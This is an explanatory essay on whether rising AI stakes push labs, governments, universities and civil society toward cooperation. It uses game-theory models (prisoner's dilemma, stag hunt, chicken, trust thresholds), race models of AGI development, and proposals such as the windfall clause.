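# Whether rising AI stakes lead governments, AI labs, universities and civil society to cooperate

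## The actors, what they compete for, and what cooperation means

Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups compete over artificial intelligence (AI), but they also share many of its consequences. A drug that researchers in one country discover with AI can cure patients in others. An AI system that its operators can no longer control could harm the people who built it along with everyone else. As AI systems become more capable, the possible benefits and disasters both grow, which suggests that these groups should have more reason to cooperate. Some now ask for it openly, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up.

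But a more capable AI is also worth more to whoever has it first, and a party that fears coming second has more reason to hurry. Whether rising stakes lead to cooperation therefore also depends on how they change what one party could gain by going ahead without the others.

### The four kinds of actor

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists survival, prosperity and position in the international system as a state's main interests, and governments hope that AI will serve all three. Governments control law and public money, so they can withhold a licence, a contract or access to their territory. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues), a report on a 2019 meeting of AI organisations and policy specialists, describes American measures of that period that restricted Chinese investment and put academic exchanges with China under scrutiny.

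AI labs, meaning here the companies that train the most capable AI models, want revenue and want to be early. They also profess wider aims. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's goal of making AI benefit everyone and OpenAI's concern, in its charter, about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". These aims may be sincere. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that companies care only about profit, but they do so to examine a worst case that they say they don't find plausible. Labs control the models and much of the computing power, know more than anyone else about how their models behave, and can withhold a model or the facts about it. They also share a strong interest in avoiding a serious accident. One expert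 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought that developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the American nuclear accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn on the whole industry.

Universities want discoveries, students and research funds. They control expertise, which they can withhold. Their position used to be stronger. In 2018, Esposito and Tse judged in *Why working together is the only way to reap the benefits* that most AI innovations had so far come from academia, with governments contributing mainly as buyers. But they also saw companies bidding up researchers' pay.

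Civil society consists of organised groups outside government and business, including campaign groups, professional bodies, unions and independent evaluators. Their aims differ. A union may care most about jobs, for example, and an evaluator about accidents. They can give or refuse legitimacy, and they can put pressure on those with powers they lack, such as the power to switch off a data centre. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public backs it. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable.

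*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists labs, universities, nations and open-source communities together as actors that can each restrain AI development or speed it up, but it warns that this does not show they all face the same payoffs. The warning is fair, because a university that publishes a faster training method adds to the race to develop AI, while a campaign group builds no AI and so isn't a competitor. Most formal models therefore have two labs or two states as players and include universities and civil society, if at all, as influences on what those players stand to gain.

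### Competing and cooperating at once

Askell and colleagues define a company in an AI race as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and as defecting if it lets that level drop. By this definition, two labs that both maintain decent safety testing are cooperating even while they compete for customers, researchers and chips. Some other kinds of cooperation between companies hurt the public. Antitrust law forbids companies to end a price war by agreement, for example, because the war is bad for them but good for their customers. Cooperation on safety is different because the harm it prevents would fall on the public too.

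Business researchers call the mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The economists Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff made the word popular with a 1996 book. World Wide Words, a site on the English language, credits the word to Ray Noorda, who ran the software company Novell, and *Preaching Love Thy Competitor* (Fisher, 1992) shows him using it four years before the book. Novell tried to help the whole market for computer networks grow and trusted that its own share would grow with it. Meanwhile, Microsoft was making products that worked with Novell's software, because customers insisted, and building a rival to it. The Sealshipt Oyster System had already used the word by 1913 to describe dealers who worked together for the good of the system and competed for customers in the same city.

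Brandenburger and Nalebuff's original model of coopetition was broader than the current use of the term. It included "complementors", firms whose products make one's own more valuable, as software does for hardware. A university that trains a lab's future staff looks more like a complementor than a competitor. According to *Co-opetition in logistics and supply chain management research*, later work narrowed coopetition to competitors that compete and collaborate at the same time, the sense used in a 2000 paper by Maria Bengtsson and Sören Kock. Bengtsson and Kock also advised keeping cooperative and competitive activities apart, in time or in place, which *Striking the right balance in tension management* calls the separation principle. Lindström and Polsa (2016), in *Coopetition close to the customer*, write that rivals usually compete close to the customer, in sales and marketing, and cooperate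 far from the customer, in logistics, production and research.

This carries over to AI only in part. A shared test for dangerous behaviour in models fits easily, since it is far from the customer and leaves each lab free to sell what it likes. Coordinating the pace of development does not fit, because speed is what labs compete on. The motives also differ. Brandenburger and Nalebuff write in *The Rules of Co-opetition* that rivals team up to save costs, to take on a project too big or risky for one firm, or to trade skills. These all benefit the partners, whereas much of the case for cooperation on AI rests on harm to people outside the partnership.

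The spelling "coopertition", with an extra *r*, belongs mostly to FIRST, an American non-profit that runs robotics contests for school students. It called its 2000 game "Co-Opertition FIRST" and now marks the word as its trademark. Daniel Ervin, the head of a business-development agency, reportedly applied the word to partnerships between rival software vendors from 1995, so FIRST may not have been the first to use it. FIRST's *Coopertition* page refers to "unqualified kindness and respect", but the contest relied on scoring incentives. One team's page on the season, *2000*, reports that the winner of a qualifying match received three times the loser's score in ranking points, so nobody wanted to crush an opponent. The patent text *Method for Creating Coopertition*, which goes back to a January 2003 application, describes a later rule that gives the winner its own score plus twice the loser's,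 so a 60–10 win earns 80 points and a 50–40 win earns 130. Each side still wants to win but also wants its opponent to score well. FIRST could create this incentive because it kept the score. Rival governments have no such referee, and rival labs have one only if a government takes that role.

### One table and three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, but the theory doesn't predict which one they will reach.

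Suppose two labs each choose whether to cooperate, by keeping to an acceptable level of care, or to defect, by taking less care to move faster. A payoff is a number showing how good an outcome is for one lab, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell gives Lab A's payoff first, then Lab B's.

| | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

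This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. A therefore defects whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by cooperating. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, describes a defence minister deciding whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones. The minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival state keeps to the limits, and the worst is to keep to the limits while the rival speeds up. If both states speed up, they end up worse off than if both had accepted the limits.

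Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table turns the game into a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both labs now do best when both are careful, so a lab that expects the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. A lab that expects the other to defect will still defect, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both are careless, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

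Swapping the 1s and the 2s in the original table instead gives the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Joint defection is now the worst outcome for both labs, but a lab that expects the other to give way still does best by pressing on. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which one lab yields and the other does not, and each has a motive to look as if it will never yield.

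The payoffs are usually written as *T* (temptation) for defecting alone, *R* (reward) for joint cooperation, *P* (punishment) for joint defection and *S* (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Their order is *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* in the prisoner's dilemma, *R* > *T* > *P* > *S* in the stag hunt and *T* > *R* > *S* > *P* in chicken. Only the order matters for these equilibria, so higher stakes have to change the order to change the game. If every number in the table becomes ten times larger, the stakes are ten times higher and both labs still defect.

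*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which the ranking of joint safety and joint unsafe play changes. In any single round, two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1 each, so both do better by being unsafe and there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, joint safety is worth more. The players then have a reason to want joint restraint, but the unsafe move still earns more points in each round.

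Researchers disagree about which game describes the real AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most tasks), and argues against that view. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for the racers themselves that it is a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt. Cobben and colleagues link capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. They had an AI model sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. It found strategic interaction in 604 of them and matched each of those to three games on average, partly because they had told it to be inclusive. Even so, a verbal description of a risk rarely determines the order of the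 payoffs, and people who agree on the facts of an AI race can disagree about the game because they put different values on winning and on disaster.

### Harms and benefits that spill over

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it. Askell and colleagues mention software that estimates whether an accused person should stay in custody before trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer, while the courts that buy it and the company that sells it may lose nothing. A company left to itself will spend too little on preventing such harm. A catastrophe that also struck the company would be only partly external, but the company would still count only its own share of the loss, and it could not pay more in damages than it had.

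A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is an example. Every lab can use it, including those that did not help fund it, so each has a reason to wait for another to do the work. Esposito and Tse write that superintelligence, if it comes, should be "a global public good". That would depend on its owners choosing to share it, because a paid service shuts out anyone who does not pay. Some of the dangers of AI, unlike its benefits, are shared whatever anyone chooses. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control over superintelligence a "public cost" that threatens both the developer and its rival.

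### Costly and cheap cooperation

Some cooperative acts require an actor to give up something it could have kept for itself. A lab may delay releasing a finished model while a rival's is on sale, or share a safety technique it spent a year developing. A government may let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Other acts, such as signing a declaration of principles or sending speakers to a joint conference, require almost no sacrifice.

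A real sacrifice is better evidence than a promise that a lab intends to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that plans to defect gets 4 if its rival cooperates and 2 if its rival defects, so it has good reason to promise cooperation. Even in the stag hunt, a lab that plans to defect out of fear does better if its rival cooperates (3 against 2). Honest and dishonest labs will therefore make the same promises, but a lab that planned to defect would lose by making a real sacrifice. Askell and colleagues expect a company that values trust to give up more to prove that it means to cooperate.

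Promises of future sacrifice fall in between. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI gave up little by making this promise but would give up a great deal by keeping it, and the wording leaves room to argue over which rivals qualify. Amodei's call for pacing likewise demands little sacrifice from Anthropic unless it slows down while its competitors do not.

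Cooperation that takes little effort can still be useful. Sharing a warning about a security flaw may take one lab an afternoon and save another from a serious accident. Participants at an earlier meeting in the series that Duettmann and colleagues describe recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to create precedent and infrastructure for later cooperation. That later cooperation may not follow. Brandenburger and Nalebuff recall that President Kennedy proposed a joint moon mission to Khrushchev in 1961 and again at the United Nations in 1963, but neither proposal led to one. The two countries first flew together in 1975, six years after the American landing, when neither had to give up the chance of reaching the moon first.

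## Five conditions that make cooperation worthwhile

If the order of the payoffs determines which game two labs are in, then increasing cooperation requires changing the payoffs or what the labs expect of each other. In 2019, Askell and colleagues identified five ways in which such changes can help. They wrote about companies, not states, and began with the incentives that already make companies in other industries careful.

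### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Drug companies have as much reason to hurry as AI labs, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that markets, courts and regulators already make established industries bear much of the cost of their own failures. Customers pay less for a product they think unsafe, courts award damages to the people it injures, and regulators can fine the maker or keep the product off the market.

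They expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Few customers can judge how safe a complex model is, just as few can judge aviation software. Customers could wait to see which products fail, but the first serious failure may be irreversible. Labs also lack information, because their engineers cannot fully explain a neural network's decisions or test every possible input. A lab may therefore release a harmful system believing it is safe. Courts have trouble with harms that no single company caused, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and future generations cannot sue.

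Few regulations targeted AI in 2019, and Askell and colleagues thought such rules would be hard to write. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, labs could move to another country, and regulators might respond too late to prevent harm. Bad rules can even increase the risk to the public, but good ones can help the companies they restrict. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to the paper, gives the example of airlines, which benefit commercially because governments investigate every incident in detail.

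Competition then makes labs even less careful. Suppose one lab moves money from safety testing into faster development. This raises its chance of finishing first and lowers its rivals' chances, so they have a reason to make the same cut. Once they have all made it, their positions in the race are roughly unchanged, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worthwhile. The incentive to cut safety testing is stronger when the leading labs are close together, and even stronger if progress comes in sudden leaps. A lab whose tools for cyber attack and defence were ten years ahead of everyone else's could use them to undermine its competitors, and what customers thought of its products would hardly matter.

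### The five factors

Take one lab and write its four payoffs as letters: *a* if both labs cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone, and *d* if both defect. (These are *R*, *S*, *T* and *P* in the older notation.) Let *p* be the probability, in this lab's judgement, that the other lab will cooperate. If it cooperates, it gets *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*. If it defects, it gets *c* or *d* with the same probabilities. Cooperation is worthwhile when its average payoff is higher:

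*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Each of the five factors is a change to one letter. The examples in the table come from OpenAI.

| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Labs disclose how much they invest in safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | At Risk Salon events, fraud and compliance staff from different companies exchange methods |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers that gave up lead solder had little to fear from one that did not, because it could not sell in the EU |
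| Low advantage | *c* falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains nothing, because they do not fit most devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | The Three Mile Island accident led the whole nuclear industry to fund a body that evaluates plants |

The last name can mislead because a large shared downside corresponds to a low *d*, meaning that joint defection is very bad for both labs. A footnote in the paper appears to swap *b* and *c*, but the inequality shows that a higher *b* and a lower *c* favour cooperation.

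The factors affect one another. If joint cooperation becomes more valuable to both labs, each has more reason to cooperate and can see that the other does too, so *p* usually rises with *a*. Distrust spreads in the same way, since a lab that expects its rival to cut corners is more likely to cut them itself, which confirms the rival's suspicions. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend some forgiveness, so that one mistake or misunderstanding doesn't lead to escalating distrust.

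### How much trust is enough

Moving the terms of the inequality around gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

On the left is what the lab gains by cooperating with a rival that cooperates, weighted by the chance of having such a rival. On the right is what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects, weighted by the chance of that. If *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, both differences are positive and the lab should cooperate when

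*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the minimum probability of the other side cooperating that makes cooperation worthwhile. The two conditions hold in a stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma *c* is greater than *a*, so the formula gives a meaningless number.

The payoffs *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1 form a prisoner's dilemma. On average, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is more at every value of *p*. Even a lab that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so no amount of trust makes cooperating the better choice.

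If *a* rises to 6, perhaps because customers will pay much more for AI from an industry with a good safety record, cooperating is worth 6*p*, which exceeds 1 + 4*p* when *p* is above 1/2. If *d* also falls to 0.5, because carelessness on both sides has become more damaging, the threshold drops to 1/3.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | When cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Never |
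| 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | *p* above 1/2 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | *p* above 1/3 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | *p* above 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −3 | *p* below 0.6 |

The fourth row doubles every payoff in the second, but the threshold stays at 1/2 because both differences in the formula double and the 2s cancel. Raising all the payoffs in proportion therefore doesn't change when cooperation is worthwhile, here or in the prisoner's dilemma. Larger stakes matter when they change *a* − *c* relative to *d* − *b*. Suppose AI becomes more valuable and *a* rises from 3 to 6, but *c* rises from 5 to 8 because a lab that goes ahead alone can collect the extra value too. The lab still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperative rival.

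This holds for payoffs but not necessarily for money, because Askell and colleagues assume that payoffs already include each lab's attitude to risk. If a lab values its second billion dollars less than its first, doubling the money does not double its payoffs, so its threshold may move.

The last row of the table shows that fear of disaster does not always bring labs together. It uses the original numbers but lowers *d* from 1 to −3. Joint defection is now the worst outcome, so the game is chicken. Cooperating is still worth 3*p*, while defecting is worth 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 3, so cooperation is better only when *p* is below 0.6. A lab that thinks its rival is as likely to defect as not should cooperate, for an average of 1.5 against 1. If it becomes 80% confident that the rival will cooperate, it should defect, for an average of 3.4 against 2.4. More trust makes the lab less careful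 because it expects the rival to prevent the disaster.

A worse disaster, with *d* at −8, makes cooperation worthwhile for any *p* below 0.8. But however low *d* goes, a lab that is certain its rival will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Raising *b* has the same limitation. If a lab that cooperates alone got 2 instead of 0 in the original game, cooperation would be worthwhile only when *p* was below 1/3. Two labs that are each confident the other will cooperate will keep cooperating only if *a* exceeds *c*, so *a* must rise or *c* must fall. Askell and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their notes, where they exclude from their claims about trust "anti-coordination games", in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

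The chicken example also leaves *b* at 0, which assumes that a rival's carelessness doesn't harm a careful lab. If one careless lab could cause the disaster for everybody, *b* would fall along with *d*, and a lab could not protect itself just by being careful. The same fear can therefore lead to different games, depending on whether one lab's carelessness can harm the others.

### How people respond to the payoffs

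Making a one-shot prisoner's dilemma milder affects whether people cooperate, even though a player who cared only about their own payoff would defect in every version. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 1,993 people played such games for money. The main experiments used eight games that varied three things separately: how much better joint cooperation was than joint defection (*a* against *d*), how tempting it was to exploit a cooperator (*c* against *a*), and how much a player lost by cooperating with a defector (*d* against *b*).

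Cooperation rose with the gap between *a* and *d* in all three experiments. The temptation to exploit a cooperator clearly reduced cooperation when each person played all eight games, but had no significant effect when each person played only one. The loss from cooperating alone had no significant effect in any experiment. These results favour shared upside and shared downside more than low exposure. They also don't fit the threshold formula very well, because it compares *a* with *c* and *d* with *b*, but never *a* with *d*. One explanation Gächter and colleagues consider is that players care about the pair's result as well as their own.

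Earlier evidence pointed the other way. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the risk of being the only one to cooperate best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her data without the games that did not meet the usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect once they controlled for the gap between *a* and *d*. Their own experiments are also better suited to the question, since the studies Mengel combined differed in many ways besides the payoffs. But all of this evidence comes from individuals playing anonymously, whereas an AI lab knows who its rivals are and answers to investors.

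None of these experiments tests whether larger stakes change behaviour. Gächter and colleagues measured each gap as a percentage, which stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by ten. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* comes closer by comparing three stag hunts. Increasing the reward for choosing the better reply did not change what people chose, as long as the relative riskiness of the two choices stayed the same. Changing the relative riskiness made a large difference. This agrees with the arithmetic, at least for stag hunts.

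### What the model leaves out

Askell and colleagues acknowledge their model's simplifications. They assume that labs either cooperate or defect, though a real lab can spend a little more or a little less on safety. They also assume that labs defect on purpose, but a real lab may do so by accident, by not foreseeing the effects of a small safety budget. Finally, they assume that each lab understands perfectly what the other is doing. In practice, two labs that agree to test their AI models "adequately" may sincerely disagree about whether either has kept the agreement, and then neither knows when to respond.

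The analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which may be wrong. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and will know more about the market and the rules, and some business research finds that late movers often do better. If that is true of AI, *c* is lower than labs think and they have less reason to race. The analysis still applies if the race goes on indefinitely, with each lab trying to stay ahead, as long as no lab has secured a permanent lead.

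Treating the choice as a single event probably makes cooperation look less likely than it is, since labs that expect to deal with each other again have more to lose by defecting. Very fast progress would weaken this deterrent, because the first defection might decide the outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the choice as a continuing one, in which evenly matched firms pause while their capabilities are not too far above what safety work can handle, and race once the gap is larger. The same two firms may therefore cooperate at one time and race at another.

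### Four ways to change the incentives

Some labs may misjudge their payoffs in ways that make cooperation look less worthwhile than it is. A lab that thinks safety risks are negligible sets *d* too high, and one that thinks only about beating its rival may undervalue what both would gain from cooperation. Askell and colleagues recommend promoting accurate beliefs. They expect that correcting an excessive concern with relative gains would improve all four payoffs as the lab sees them, and that correcting exaggerated ideas of conflict would reduce exposure and advantage. Public commitments can also raise trust by showing each lab that others share its concerns. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. But accurate beliefs help only where the existing ones are wrong, and a lab that learns *c* really is 5 and *a* really is 3 will defect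 with more confidence.

Joint research can change the payoffs. A shared solution to a safety problem reduces exposure, because a careful lab gives up less by using it, and reduces advantage, because a careless lab gains less by going without it. Working together also shows each lab what the others are doing, which Askell and colleagues connect with trust and shared downside. Joint projects in areas such as health make the shared upside more concrete. The obstacles include trade secrets and competition law. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the perception that antitrust enforcers might act can stop a cautious company from cooperating, and quotes Anthropic asking for clearer rules on working together on safety standards.

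Greater openness would let labs check on each other. They could admit outside visitors, pay people who find flaws in their systems, or explain their decisions to release models. Askell and colleagues expect this to increase trust and reduce exposure and advantage. They prefer that rivals take turns opening up in small steps, because each then gains less by cheating at any one step. They also associate this gradual approach with shared downside. Full openness would be a mistake, since some models are easy to misuse and some data is private. Where *c* is greater than *a*, as in the original example, openness that only raises trust achieves nothing, and in the game of chicken it can do harm.

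The remaining strategy is to reward care or punish carelessness, through public praise and criticism, money, the law, or privileges such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Askell and colleagues think this could improve all five factors at once, and the original example suggests why. Suppose a regulator fines any careless lab 3 points, whatever the other lab does. Then *c* falls from 5 to 2 and *d* falls from 1 to −2. Cooperating is still worth 3*p*, but defecting is now worth only 4*p* − 2, which is less at every possible *p*. Each lab now does best by being careful even if it doesn't trust the other at all, and any fine above 2 would have the same effect. But the regulator has to be able to recognise carelessness and to fine every lab in the race, including any that moves abroad to avoid the fines.

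## When larger benefits encourage sharing and when they intensify the race

More valuable AI raises both the payoff for labs that develop it carefully together (*a* in the notation of the five conditions) and the payoff for a lab that cuts corners and develops it alone (*c*). Which payoff rises more depends largely on what the loser of the race receives.

### Dividing the prize

Suppose two evenly matched labs are competing to build an AI system that will earn 100 in total. The winner earns most of this, and the loser earns the rest by selling a second-best version. If both labs are careful, nothing goes wrong and each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, the careless lab always wins. But a system built by a careless lab has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing.

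If the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40, two careful labs can each expect 50 on average. A lab that is careless while its rival is careful has an 80% chance of getting 60, or 48 on average, so it does better by being careful too. If it expects its rival to be careless, it will also be careless, because it then gets 40 on average instead of 32. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each lab does best by matching the other. Its trust threshold is 0.8, meaning that a lab does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to be careful. The remaining rows of the table double the total to 200 and divide it in different ways.

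| Winner gets | Loser gets | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | When cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 32 | 48 | 40 | *p* above 0.8 |
| 120 | 80 | 100 | 64 | 96 | 80 | *p* above 0.8 |
| 110 | 90 | 100 | 72 | 88 | 80 | *p* above 0.4 |
| 160 | 40 | 100 | 32 | 128 | 80 | Never |

Doubling both the winner's and the loser's share of the benefits doesn't change how much trust the labs need to cooperate. If the total benefit instead grows by 100 and the winner and loser split the increase equally, the labs need only half as much trust. If the winner takes the whole increase, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the loser gets as much as before.

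These figures assume that each lab cares only about its own earnings. If each instead cared only about its lead over the other, a lab in the third row would defect, although it would expect to earn less than by cooperating. Two careful labs get 100 each, so neither is ahead, but a lab that is careless alone expects 88 against its rival's 72, a lead of 16. The risk of disaster does little to stop it, because a disaster leaves both labs level. A milder rivalry can also lead a lab to defect. If it subtracts half its rival's earnings from its own, it values both labs being careful at 50 and being careless alone at 52.

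### Wealth and power

People usually value extra money less as they get richer. Suppose an actor with $1 billion values each doubling of its wealth equally. If a prize would raise its wealth to $2 billion, half the prize is worth about 58% as much to it as the whole. If the prize would raise its wealth to $1,024 billion, which is ten doublings, half the prize gives it about nine doublings and is worth 90% as much. The actor should then prefer a guaranteed half to any chance below 90% of winning everything, so a larger prize makes sharing more attractive. This applies better to people and governments than to a company whose many shareholders each own a small part of it, since those shareholders may value the company's second trillion dollars almost as much as its first.

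Power over a rival works differently. Two states that both double their military strength are no stronger relative to each other, so a larger total gives them nothing to share. But more strength can eventually stop being useful. Stafford and Trager (2022) point out in *The IAEA Solution* that a state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more nuclear warheads. They expect AI to be more competitive, because controlling a sufficiently advanced system might give a state new capabilities whose limits nobody can predict. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a lab can spend its profits on computing power or political influence.

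### How the number of labs matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model labs that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a lab's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more labs, the labs put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

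They also find that above a critical number of labs, the risk is so high that even the lab that wins the race to AGI should expect to lose overall, but the labs race anyway. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Doom would harm a lab whether or not it had taken part, so labs "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

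A simplified example with two labs shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −20 to each lab, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. The winner can then expect 6 − 8, or −2, and the loser −8, so both labs would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one lab goes ahead, the other can expect −8 if it stays out and −5 if it races with an even chance of winning, so it races. It would stay out if it were sure that its rival would too, since 0 is better than −2. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, the winner could expect 4, and a lab would go ahead even if its rival had stopped.

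Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this pressure may explain why labs call for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds everyone lets each lab spend more on safety without falling behind. The model also complicates the case for limiting labs' computing power. Giving each lab more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom only when there are more labs than the critical number. With fewer labs, extra resources can make AGI safer because the labs spend some of them on safety.

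Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates what each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, *B*, from a prize, Π, that goes only to the commercial winner. With *N* labs, the contested share of their total gains is π = Π/(Π + *NB*). Each lab speeds up until the danger added by arriving one month sooner reaches

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*r* is the monthly rate at which labs discount future gains, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The first term contains *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the effect of competing for the prize. A rule that set one speed for all labs to maximise their joint gains would stop at *r*, which is 0.25% a month in Gan's main scenario, compared with about 8.3% for three racing labs.

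If Π and *B* both grow tenfold, π stays the same and so does the speed of the race. If only Π grows, the labs speed up. With a contested share of 25%, three labs put 8% of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. With a contested share of 50%, they put in 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With a contested share of 75%, they put in 95% and the chance is 81%. The middle case is an assumption, since Gan took its catastrophe figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that the labs would put in 50%. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their size.

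Adding labs also raises the risk in this scenario, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Polborn reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 model, players choose how far to pursue an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of more labs therefore depends on how a model represents the danger, so the 2026 result may not hold in general.

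The two 2026 models also differ on what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. According to UChicago Harris, a lab that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small slowdown leads rivals to slow down only if the contested prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway. Otherwise they speed up. Even when one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

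### Promising to give the winnings away

If the gap between winning and losing drives the race, labs could agree in advance to narrow it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit early to donating much of their profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits become extremely large. They would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, then 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

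In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of those profits. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of such success, and would then owe the same amount every year forever, the promise would cost it about $649 million in present value. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A company can therefore afford to sign while success is unlikely, but the low expected cost also makes its signature weak evidence that it would pay.

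O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the windfall clause to spread wealth and protect people who lose their jobs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether it could also make a race safer. The paper builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), in which each lab has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another lab wins without a disaster, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the winner. At *e* = 0 the rival's victory is as good as its own, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

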